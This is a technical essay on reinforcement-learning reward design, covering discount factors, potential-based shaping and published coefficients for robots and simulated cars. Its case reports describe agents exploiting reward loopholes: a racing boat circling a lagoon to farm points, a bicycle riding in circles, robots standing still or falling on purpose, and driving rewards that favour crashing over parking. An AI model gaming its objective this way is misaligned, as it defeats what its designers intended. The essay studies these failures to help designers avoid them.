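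The discount factor also applies per step. A factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to about 0.82 per second when each step lasts 0.05 seconds, but about 0.67 when each step lasts 0.025 seconds. Discounting reduces a bonus ten seconds away to 13% of its original value in the first case and 1.8% in the second. De Asis and Sutton avoid this by choosing a discount factor per second and converting it to a per-step value. For a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds, a factor of 0.5 per second becomes about 0.98 per step. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) adjusts the discount factor even in comparison runs that leave the rewards unadjusted, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

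If a designer shortens the time step and adjusts only the discount factor to match, the incentive to end early can return. Suppose the walking robot's steps last 0.05 seconds and γ is 0.99. Halving the step while keeping the discount per second constant raises γ to about 0.995. The robot now loses almost 20 points by staying up for the same length of time, just below the penalty for falling. If the designer halves the step again, the robot loses about 40 points by staying up, so falling gives it a higher return.

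Researchers can compensate by scaling the rewards as well. *ACERAC* (2021) tests a learning algorithm designed for short time steps. When it makes the steps 3 or 10 times shorter, it divides the rewards by the same number and raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99^(1/3) or 0.99^(1/10). Dividing the rewards keeps the totals of per-step terms about the same, but it would shrink a one-off term. With steps ten times shorter, the walking robot's penalty for falling would drop from 20 to 2, while the total penalty for staying up would remain about 10. Designers should therefore scale only the per-step terms. If steps vary in length, no single scale factor works, and De Asis and Sutton multiply each reward by the time that has actually passed.

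### Shaping terms that cancel

A *shaping term* is a reward term that the designer adds to guide or speed up learning, and not to measure the desired outcome. The bonus for touching the ball is one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged however large its numbers are. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state s, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

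F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016) illustrates the idea in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides named after the paper. A bicycle has to travel along a row of states to a goal worth 100 points. It loses 1 point on each move before the last, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, riding forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still adds 3 points but a move back subtracts 3, so riding forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

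The same cancellation happens with discounting. When the agent arrives in a state at step t, it receives γΦ of that state, which the return multiplies by γ^t. At the next step it leaves and loses Φ of the same state, which the return multiplies by γ^(t+1). The two amounts are equal, so they cancel, and over a trajectory of T steps only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state s_0 does not depend on the policy. The other part of the shaping return, the discounted potential of the latest state, shrinks to zero if the agent continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping then changes every policy's expected return by the same constant. Multiplying all the potentials by 1,000 makes every shaping reward 1,000 times larger without changing the best policy.

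The coefficients are especially misleading here because individual shaping rewards can look absurd. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent fetches coffee and should avoid breaking the decorations. The paper's computed shaping rewards give the agent 0.1 points per step for making no further progress once it has the coffee, and 1.0 point for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode. A reviewer would probably object to both. But with γ = 0.9, receiving 0.1 points per step for ever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0 point, the same as the agent gets at once for breaking a decoration. The shaping therefore favours neither option, and the agent's preference between them depends only on the original reward.

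The walking robot's effort cost can cancel in the same way. If γ is 0.99, every state has a potential of 10 and the end of the episode has a potential of zero, then each ordinary step adds 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 points and the last step adds −10. An effort cost of 0.1 per step plus a penalty of 10 for ending the episode therefore has a discounted total of −10, whenever the episode ends. Ten points is also the break-even penalty for falling in an episode that would otherwise never end. On these two terms alone, the robot scores higher by staying up if the penalty is larger than 10 and by falling if it is smaller.

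### When the cancellation fails

Several of the guarantee's conditions depend on things a reviewer may not see. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how the end of an episode can break the guarantee. In one example, an agent can reach a goal worth 0 points with a potential of 1,000, or a goal worth 100 points with a potential of 10. At γ = 0.99, shaping makes the 0-point goal look better, with a total of 990 points against about 110. The agent never leaves the final state, so shaping never subtracts that state's potential. Grześ's remedy is to set a state's potential to zero when it ends a trajectory, though the state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it.

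Potential-based shaping can change which policy is best if trajectories end in states with different potentials. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this also happens when trajectories end only because they reach a step limit. The size of the effect depends on the discount factor. If two possible final states differ by 100 in potential, ending in one rather than the other after 1,000 steps changes the discounted return by 0.004 points at γ = 0.99 and 37 points at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, Klassen's slides add the requirement that every policy eventually reaches the end.

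The discount factor in the shaping formula also has to match the one in the learning algorithm. Suppose a robot is next to its goal, in a state with a potential of 50, and gets 10 points for finishing. With the correct formula at γ = 0.99, waiting gives −0.5 points per step, or a discounted total of −50 if the robot waits for ever. Finishing gives −50 + 10 = −40, which is better by exactly the 10 points for finishing. If the designer forgets γ and writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), waiting gives 0 but finishing still gives −40, so the robot gets the most reward by staying next to the goal for ever. This mistake is easy to miss when the discount factor is in a different file from the reward function.

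Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in endless tasks, shaping is sure to preserve the ranking of behaviours only if they all have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise the constants −Φ(s_0) differ, and a higher shaped return may only reflect an easier or harder start.

Even an incorrect potential leaves the order of policies unchanged, provided that it is zero at the end of an episode, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). The method in that paper improves its potential during training, with help from a model that interprets images. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns about potentials that change during training. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent entered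 but keeps the old one for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel.

The size of the potentials can still affect learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for simple algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of those values. The potential gives the agent a first guess, and a poor guess can take a long time to correct. Bahrpeyma also reports that in Müller and Kudenko's experiments with neural networks, adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory it makes no difference to the best policy. So a designer may have good reason to tune the potentials, but their size does not show how much anything matters.

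Ordinary hand-written shaping has no such guarantee. Grześ explains that early attempts at shaping often went wrong because the agent got a reward for entering an area and no penalty for leaving, so it kept coming back. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that any form other than theirs may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma points out that other forms are not always harmful. A small bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane may never change the best way to drive on an empty road, but the designer has to compare returns to know that, as with any other term. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that a designer who sees the faster learning may not notice the loss.

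## Failure reports from robotics and games

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner who keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal by luck, so a reward for getting closer seems sensible. According to Ng, Harada and Russell's paper on shaping, the agent received a reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

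In several of the best-known stories like this one, other coefficients on the same terms would not have repaired the behaviour. People often cite these stories as evidence that reward functions are hard to balance, so we need to apply this test, from the first section, to each of them.

### Circling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent earns 1 point for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. Each lap of a circle 10 metres across earns 10 points, because the bicycle gets 10 metres closer on one half of the lap and moves away on the other. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points. The agent can earn the same from ten laps, and more if it keeps circling.

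A bonus for reaching the goal could outweigh the reward for riding in circles, but the bonus needed would depend on how long the ride may last. With a limit of 10 kilometres, it would have to exceed about 3,150 points, and with a limit of 20 kilometres, about twice that. Subtracting a point for each metre the bicycle moves away from the goal is easier and makes every circle earn zero. Because this fix changes what the term measures, the bicycle is an example of a wrong term rather than a wrong weight.

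An agent could earn more from this reward by riding to the goal and circling beside it than by circling at the start. It would earn a point for every metre on the way there, compared with one for every 3.1 metres on the circle. So if the real reward resembled this one, the agent also failed to find the best policy under the faulty reward, and the failure was partly due to the optimizer.

Perhaps the most famous loop of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's own score. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each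 lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

This reward has a single term, the score. Multiplying it by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so no coefficient would have helped. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but the reward had no term for finishing. If a typical human score is 100, the loop earns 120, so a finishing bonus of more than 20 points would make a typical human race worth more than the loop. Even that might not produce a good racer, because if time allowed, the agent could circle in the lagoon until shortly before the end and then finish, earning both the loop's points and the bonus.

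The boat's failure can still be called a weighting error if each target is treated as a separate term, since the game's designers could then have made the lagoon's three targets worth less. Knox and colleagues, in their list of checks for reward functions, distinguish loopholes from missing attributes. A loophole encourages a bad behaviour, and the remedy is to remove the encouragement. The remedy for a missing attribute is to add it. The boat's reward function fails both checks. Making the lagoon's targets worthless would close the loophole, but the agent would still have no incentive to finish and might find another cluster of targets.

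OpenAI suggested three repairs: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to judge the agent's episodes, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. The post reports no trial of any of them, but it includes a warning about the third. Many racing games penalize driving off the road only slightly, and an agent that applied the same small penalty in a setting with higher stakes might treat leaving the road as unimportant. The penalty's weight would be right for those games but much too small for the new setting.

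A hobbyist's project log, *Problem and Setup*, describes a reward function for a real robot car that moved at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres per second while an agent steered. The agent lost points for hitting an obstacle and received zero otherwise. The builder expected that an agent trying to maximize this total would learn to avoid collisions. A car that circled endlessly on a clear patch of floor would also avoid them, and its return would be zero, the maximum possible, whether the collision penalty was 1 point or 1,000. Circling would meet the stated aim, which was only to drive for as long as possible without a collision. A builder who wanted the car to get somewhere would have to add a reward term for that.

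### Holding a brick instead of stacking it

The next case does have coefficients that a reviewer can compare. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 7.5 seconds in all. With a reward for stacking alone, the agent never got started, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and put it in the right place. The researchers therefore added rewards for the stages on the way:

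| Stage | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

The rewards rise with each stage, and stacking earns four times as much as holding, so these terms would be hard to object to in a code review. Popov and colleagues report several failures they had not expected when designing them. In one, the agent would not stack the brick because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

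They mention this in half a sentence and don't give the coefficients they used at the time. The published values show how it could happen. Suppose the arm is holding the brick and 100 steps remain. If it holds on, it earns 25 points. If it tries to stack, suppose it spends 10 steps with the brick too low to count as grasped and not yet in place, and drops the brick and earns nothing more if it fails. Ignoring the small reward for having its fingers near the brick, success earns 1 point for each of the last 90 steps. Trying therefore earns more on average than holding on only if the attempt succeeds more than 25/90 of the time, or about 28%.

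An agent that has just learned to grasp will rarely succeed at stacking. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt to stack is worth 0.9 points on average, while holding on to the brick is worth 25. The best agents in the paper stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, which makes an attempt worth 86 points. The same coefficients therefore favour holding on early in training and stacking once the agent is skilled, so a reviewer who has the finished robot in mind will see nothing wrong with them.

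Raising the stacking reward from 1 to 10 would lower the break-even success rate to 2.8%, which a clumsy agent might reach by accident. So this is partly a weighting problem, although the weights are wrong only for an agent that can't yet do the task. Popov and colleagues instead added smoothly varying rewards. While the arm holds the brick, the reward now rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the brick approaches its place on top of the other one. By the arithmetic above, this should make the problem worse, because holding the brick right next to its destination now earns up to 0.5 a step, so attempting to stack it raises the expected return only if the attempt succeeds more than 56% of the time.

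Even so, agents learned the full task from the ordinary starting position only with this reward function, out of the four tested. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it learned nothing more. The smooth term probably worked because it led the arm to bring the brick to the one place where stacking could happen by chance. A designer can compare returns to see which policy is best, but here that comparison would have been a poor guide to which reward function to train with.

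The researchers also solved the problem without changing the reward. They started some episodes partway through the task, in states taken from the path of an agent that could already stack. With these starting points, the plain reward for stacking was enough, and every run learned a robust policy within a million steps. This suggests that the agents had earlier struggled mostly to find the stacked position at all. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, address the same difficulty. *RSL-RL* (2025), a paper on a software library for training robots, cites a robot that learned to open a door while balancing on two legs, with a single yes-or-no reward for the task. The library lets the designer restrict the curiosity bonus to chosen parts of the robot's state, and someone reading the reward terms could overlook that choice too.

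Popov and colleagues describe two more failures. In one, the agent flipped the brick over because the software calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The term itself was wrong, since any positive coefficient on it rewards flipping. In the other, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Only retraining could show whether this failure came from a missing term or from too small a coefficient on stacking. The grasping term gives the same reward for a good grip as for a useless one, which suggests a missing term. But the full sum already favours a good grip, because only a good grip leads to the stacking reward, so a larger coefficient on stacking might have been enough.

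### Robots that stand still

The best examples of misjudged weights come from legged robots. These robots have to follow a commanded velocity without wasting effort or damaging themselves by shaking, and the penalties meant to discourage bad movement also discourage movement in general.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published all nine of their coefficients for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They multiply every coefficient by the length of a time step, so each number below is a rate per second. The last column gives the result for some invented but moderate values:

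| Term | Coefficient | Example | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded velocity | 1 | perfect | +1 |
| Following the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | perfect | +0.5 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | −4 | 0.1 metres per second | −0.04 |
| Joint torques, squared and added | −0.00002 | 12 joints at 20 newton metres | −0.096 |
| Collisions of knees and shanks | −0.001 | one limb in contact throughout | −0.001 |

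Vertical velocity has the largest coefficient in the sum, but with these values its penalty is less than half the torque penalty, whose coefficient is 200,000 times smaller. Someone judging by the coefficients would still be right that the collision penalty is small. A knee that scraped along the ground for a whole 20-second episode would reduce the total by 0.02 points, compared with the 30 points available for following commands.

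The velocity term is easy to misread in another way. Rudin and colleagues use the usual exponential form, exp(−error²/0.25), so perfect tracking earns 1. A robot that stands still has an error equal to the commanded speed, and if that speed is low, it still earns most of the reward:

| Commanded speed (metres per second) | Velocity reward for standing still |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 |
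| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 |

If the command includes no turn, the stationary robot also collects the full 0.5 for its turning rate. At a commanded speed of 0.25 metres per second, it therefore earns 1.28 of a possible 1.5 points per second. Perfect walking would add only 0.22, so standing still is the better policy if walking incurs more than that in extra penalties. At 1 metre per second, the extra penalties could be more than four times as large before standing still became the better policy. The same coefficients can therefore favour a robot that runs when told to run but stands still when told to walk slowly.

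Rudin and colleagues report that their robot always ended up trotting, so the penalties can't have been large enough to stop it from moving under most commands. But it often moved with faults, such as dragging a leg or holding its body too high or too low. The team removed these faults by tuning the reward weights, and the policy then worked on the physical robot. This case passes the reweighting test the most clearly of any here. It is also the most briefly reported, in a couple of sentences of a paper about something else.

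The coefficients did not all carry over to other robots. The researchers changed no rewards for an older ANYmal, or for one carrying an arm that added about 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalties and made several changes to the motor control. This reduction is the opposite of what one might expect from scale alone, because a light robot needs smaller torques and squaring them shrinks the term further. The two-legged Cassie needed an additional reward for standing on one foot before it would walk, and there is no record of a change in weights alone being enough, so the problem was a missing term. The H1 humanoid's configuration, as Modulabs reproduces it, drops the penalty on vertical velocity, which has the largest coefficient in Rudin's sum, and lowers the coefficient for time with the feet in the air from 2 to 0.25.

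In a forum thread called *Legged robots stand still*, a user reports applying ANYmal's reward functions to another four-legged robot, Solo12. After falling several times, Solo12 tended to stand still. The user writes that "it doesn't make sense" for a robot rewarded for following velocities to stay where it is. If the velocity term had the form that Rudin and colleagues published, the robot collected part of that reward without moving, which would partly explain the behavior. But the user had also changed the rule for ending an episode, and either change might have been responsible.

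The reward for lifting the feet can mislead in a similar way. In Rudin's sum, this term is meant to encourage longer steps and equals the time each foot spends in the air minus half a second. If the software scores a foot only when it lands, a step of 0.2 seconds counts as −0.3, and a foot that never leaves the ground counts as zero. The short steps a robot takes early in training then lose points, and raising the weight makes them lose more. Another forum user, in *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, describes a four-legged robot that moved well without this term but took no steps with it. Raising the weight did not help, which is consistent with this explanation. Lowering the half-second threshold should have helped but, according to the user, did not, so something else was probably wrong as well.

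### Phasing in the penalties

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, had the same problem with an earlier ANYmal. Low penalties on joint torque and velocity produced unnatural movements, while high penalties made the robot stand still. They call standing a "good local minimum", meaning that small changes to the policy raise the total cost, even if a very different policy would lower it.

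Their repair was to change the coefficients during training. They multiplied every cost term except those for the main objective, such as following the commanded velocity, by a factor k. It began at 0.3, and after each round of training the new value was

k_new = k_old^0.997

The factor rises to about 0.61 after 300 rounds and 0.9 after about 810, and approaches 1 without reaching it.

A made-up example shows why it helps to start with small penalties and increase them during training. Suppose the command is 1 metre per second, and standing still earns about 0.02 points per second. A beginner lurches forward, earning 0.3 for velocity and losing 0.8 for effort. A skilled walker earns 0.9 and loses 0.4. With full penalties, the skilled walker scores 0.5 and the beginner −0.5, so an agent that has only lurched will learn to stop. With penalties at 30%, lurching scores 0.06, slightly more than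 standing. The agent keeps moving and becomes more efficient, so walking still scores more than standing when the penalties reach full strength.

If that is what happened, the final coefficients were fine and the search for a good policy failed. Alternatively, standing still may have had the highest return under the full penalties, and the robot may have kept walking only because training started it in a walking policy that small changes could not get it out of. Comparing the returns of the two policies at the final coefficients would show which explanation is right. The difference matters to anyone who reuses the reward function, because a better optimizer would get the robot walking in the first case and make it stand still in the second.

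Phasing in the penalties also adds two numbers to choose. Hwangbo and colleagues say that the starting value should be low enough to prevent the initial tendency to stand still, and that it is easy to tune by watching the first hundred rounds of training. This is good practical advice, but it again means finding the balance by observation.

The discount factor acted partly as a weight in this project. Hwangbo and colleagues tuned it for each task by looking at the resulting behaviour, and found that a high value made the robot stand more naturally. They explain that this penalizes the torque needed for standing more than it penalizes movement. For walking they chose 0.9988, at which a reward loses half its value in 5.77 seconds. With a half-life of about 2 seconds, the robot performed almost as well but stood less naturally. For getting up after a fall they chose 0.993. That controller trained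 at only 20 steps per second, so its half-life was 4.93 seconds, close to the one for walking even though the lower factor looks like much heavier discounting.

The researchers estimate that someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days to design and tune the cost function and starting states for walking. The controller for getting up took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was as simple as the other tasks, but making it do so safely required several adjustments to the cost function. This took longer partly because the person training the robot was inexperienced, and partly because the researchers found safety concerns, such as hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts, "not very intuitive to embed in a cost function".

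### Robots that fall on purpose

When penalties exceed rewards at nearly every step, a robot can gain by falling early, like the walking robot in the previous section. Suppose a robot early in training earns 0.4 points per second for following commands and loses 1 point per second in penalties. Without discounting, it scores −12 points if it stays up for 20 seconds and about zero if it falls immediately.

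Different coefficients would help here. The designer could reduce the penalties until an average beginner ends with a slightly positive total reward, or add a penalty of more than 12 points for falling. The H1's configuration has a coefficient of −200 for a fall, which may serve this purpose.

Code for legged robots often takes a blunter approach. LeggedGym-Ex, an extension of the legged_gym code that Rudin and colleagues released, adds up the weighted terms at each step and can then replace a negative total with zero. Its documentation page for *legged_robot_config.py* lists this option as on by default. With the option on, the beginner above earns zero for staying up instead of −12. Falling no longer raises its total reward, and it lowers the total if staying up would have brought even one second of positive reward.

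Clipping the total reward at zero has side effects that a reader could not guess from the coefficients. Once a step's total falls below zero, further penalties don't change the reward, so they no longer distinguish a struggling robot's worst movements from its other bad ones. Clipping can also favor jerky movement. Suppose one robot kicks hard on every other step, for a total of −3, and coasts in between for +0.9, while a smoother robot earns +0.3 on every step. Over two steps, the kicking robot earns −2.1 and the smooth one earns 0.6. Clipping raises the −3 to 0, so the kicking robot earns 0.9 and beats the smooth one. The kick penalty keeps its full coefficient, but most of the penalty never reaches the optimizer.

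Clipping also doesn't prevent a robot from learning to stand still. A stationary robot told to walk at 0.5 metres per second earns 0.87 points per second under Rudin's two command terms, well above zero, and a robot early in training whose lurching earns less than that will still learn to stop. Phased-in penalties and clipping both protect a robot from penalties early in training, but clipping only removes the reason to fall, so it does little for a robot that stands still.

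### The limits of case reports

A good case report can show that a failure happened and what caused it. Hwangbo and colleagues report the closest thing to an experiment: their robot moved when penalties were low, stood still when they were high, and walked when they were phased in. OpenAI could compare the boat's score with human scores, which leaves little doubt about why it stayed in the lagoon. The forum posts are much weaker evidence because nobody isolated the cause.

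The boat and the bicycle, the two most retold stories, are poor evidence that reviewers misjudge weights, because the boat's reward lacked a term and the bicycle's had a wrong one. The dragging leg, the robot that stands still, and the brick that stays in the gripper are better evidence. In the last two cases, the coefficients may have been right for an agent that had already learned the task. If so, a reviewer who approved them would have been right about the best policy but wrong about whether training would reach it.

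Case reports can't show how often any of this occurs. People have no reason to write about the coefficients of a robot that walks well at the first attempt, so collections of cases make failure look more common than it is. They also leave out most of the ordinary failures. Rudin and colleagues say that faults in the robot's movement were frequent but don't count them, and Hwangbo's team doesn't report the settings it rejected in two days of tuning. These two biases work in opposite directions, and the cases can't show which is larger.

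The reports contain very little about what anyone believed before training. OpenAI recorded an assumption about what the game's score measured, but there were no weights to misjudge. The person with the Solo12 robot came closer to misjudging a weight. They expected the robot to move because it was rewarded for moving, apparently without asking how much of that reward it would collect by standing still. Popov and colleagues call their failures unexpected, but they may have compared 0.25 with 1.00 and drawn the wrong conclusion, or they may not have thought to compare them. All of them wrote after seeing the agent misbehave. If the training had gone well, they would have had no reason to mention their assumptions, so nobody knows how many equally confident assumptions turned out to be right.

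## An audit of published reward functions for driving

Knox and colleagues started from published reward functions, whether or not anyone had reported a fault, whereas case reports start from an agent that misbehaved. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They closely examined ten, which they say they chose arbitrarily. The preprint appeared in 2021 and the journal version in 2023.

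### Parking or crashing halfway

One of Knox and colleagues' tests compares a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose staying parked, so it should have the higher return. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a collision seems to be impossible). In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return.

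The table gives Knox and colleagues' estimates. Five of the tasks (the roundabout and the four labelled "town driving") run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The last column is derived from these estimates and gives the collision penalty above which parking would score higher, if nothing else changed.

| Task | Collision penalty | Return for crashing halfway | Return for parking | Penalty needed |
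|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 533,000 |
| Town driving (CIRL) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 17,000 |
| Highway driving | 10 | about 670 | 0 | about 680 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 662 |
| Town driving along a set path | 1 | 599 | 25 | 575 |
| Town driving (CARLA's own paper) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 501 |
| Town driving with a two-level planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 3,936 |
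| Turning at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Driving through crowds (LeTS-Drive) | about 2,330 | about −2,340 | −120 | 104 |

A penalty of 10 is ample at the intersection but far too small at the roundabout, because the car earns reward at different rates while driving. CIRL, a system from 2018, adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour to the reward ten times a second. At 60 km/h the car earns 600 points a second, so it makes up the penalty for a collision in a sixth of a second. In CARLA's own paper, the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points if it is completely wrecked, which is what it earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

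CIRL's reward function also subtracts 100 points for driving on the pavement, as many as for hitting a pedestrian. But Knox and colleagues count the pavement penalty at every step, so one second there subtracts 1,000 points.

A reward function that fails this test doesn't necessarily train a car to crash. A complete trip earns 36,000 points under CIRL's reward function, so a car that crashes halfway loses the 18,000 points it would have earned by finishing. That loss deters crashing far more than the collision penalty does, but it shrinks as the car nears its destination. Discounting also shrinks it, because with CIRL's discount factor of 0.9 per step, all future driving at 60 km/h is worth at most 600 points. The loss also doesn't help in deciding whether a dangerous car should set out at all.

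### The crash rate at which parking becomes better

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the car succeeds with probability p, driving and parking have the same expected return when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 5/6, called the *indifference point*. A car that succeeds more often than this scores higher by driving than by parking. Driving is therefore the better choice even for a car that crashes on almost one trip in six, although the crash penalty is five times the reward for success. When parking scores zero, the ratio of penalty to reward is the number of successful trips needed to make up for each crash. This is a break-even calculation like the delivery robot's, solved for the crash rate instead of a coefficient.

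In general, with G for the return of each trajectory, the indifference point is

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance that is easier to compare with human driving:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. In the example, trips of 1 km give 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 km per collision. Raising that to 2,000 km would require a crash penalty of about 20,000 points.

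Only the two reward functions that passed the first test have an indifference point. Under the other seven, a car that is certain to crash halfway still scores higher than a parked one. At the intersection, a successful turn scores 0.8, so p is about 0.835, almost the same as in the invented example. With a path of 20 metres, that is 0.11 km per collision. LeTS-Drive's reward function is stricter, with p at about 0.962, or one crash in 26 trips. Its trips are only 40 metres long, so that is 1.02 km per collision.

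For comparison, Knox and colleagues made a rough estimate of a drunk teenager's crash rate. They took the rate of police-reported collisions per kilometre for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the highest rate, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk. All nine reward functions score driving at the resulting crash rate above parking. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, scores parking higher only when the car crashes more than about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

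This implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. For CIRL's reward function to match that standard on 1 km trips, its collision penalty would have to be about 72 million points instead of 100. A reviewer who saw a coefficient that large would probably think it was a typo.

### How much depends on the assumptions

One of the seven failures, the racing reward, should not count against its designers. It comes from a video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Six of the other eight reward functions fail the first test.

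To calculate the returns, Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds, routes and the damage done in a crash. They used 1 km when they could not work out a trip's length. They also left out discounting, reasoning that it usually helps an algorithm learn and is not part of the task. The seven reward functions that failed would still fail under most changes to these assumptions. CIRL's reward function, for example, scores any crash after about two seconds of driving higher than parking. All seven would also fail if parking scored zero in every task.

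The indifference points are more fragile. Knox and colleagues analysed the intersection task with a clear view, which has a time limit of 20 seconds. When something blocks the view, the limit is 60 seconds, so a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If the other estimates stay the same, driving then scores higher than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than 35% of its attempts, up from 17%, though no coefficient has changed. Discounting has a smaller effect, lowering the 17% threshold to about 13% with the discount factor of 0.99 that the team used in training.

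LeTS-Drive's result depends even more on the assumption about parking. A parked car loses 120 points because Knox and colleagues assume it waits two minutes, until time runs out. If a car that never set out scored zero, even a perfect trip would score lower, at about −31, and the same reward function would seem to encourage too much caution instead of too much risk.

Both versions of the paper also mistakenly give the return for LeTS-Drive's crash in this calculation as −515.71, the formula's value for a collision at zero speed. The reported 1.02 km per collision fits a return of about −2,342, which includes the assumed speed. The printed return would give 0.2 km.

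The comparison with human drivers is rough for other reasons. Police reports leave out many small bumps that a simulator would count as collisions, and trips of 40 metres make the distance per collision look short. If LeTS-Drive's returns applied to trips of 1 km, the result would be one collision every 26 km, which is still about 80 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. These penalties therefore still seem too small for real roads, though the factor of 2,000 seems unreliable.

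### Penalties that keep the car parked

The main argument against such tests is that a realistic crash penalty might stop the agent from learning to drive. The car crashes often early in training. With the penalty of 20,000 from the invented example, an agent that crashes on one trip in ten loses an average of 2,000 points per trip. Staying parked scores better at that stage, so the agent may learn to do that and never get the practice it needs.

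Later work supports the worry. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several driving rewards, reports that one penalizing abrupt movements and collisions often made the car too cautious because the large safety penalties dominated. It also discusses a reward consisting only of a collision penalty, under which the best strategy is often to stay still. The second case is weaker evidence because the reward has no term for making progress, and reducing the penalty would not add one.

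Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or can treat a lenient penalty as temporary shaping. The designer first sets the true penalty at a level that reflects acceptable risk on real roads. Training then begins with a much smaller penalty, which rises to the true value as the driving improves. In the invented example, driving scores higher than parking at these penalties:

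| Trips that end in a crash | Crash penalty must be below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 1% | 990 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 |

Once the penalty reaches its true value, the training reward and the true reward have the same best policy. If the car still crashes too often by then, its best option is to stay parked, which is what the designer should want. The original argument also has a weakness, because a penalty lenient enough for a beginner is too lenient for a car that drives well. If the penalty never rises, the car finishes training under the wrong trade-off.

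Knox and colleagues did not try this schedule, and they leave learning from a reward that passes their tests for future work. Hwangbo and colleagues' walking robot learned while its penalties rose, but those penalties started at 30% of their final size. In the invented driving example, the penalty would have to rise more than 200-fold, from below 90 to 20,000.

### Where the coefficients came from

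All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Later studies have observed people doing this in the laboratory. A coefficient chosen this way reflects what worked with one algorithm, in one simulator, after a certain amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, so the final agent may optimize the reward function more strongly than those agents did. They also point out that comparisons between algorithms will tend to favour the one used for tuning.

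Trial and error may also explain why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who saw the car driving in circles would have changed the reward. But trial and error is much less likely to reveal that a penalty is thousands of times too small, because a car that crashes once every 100 km may look excellent in a simulator.

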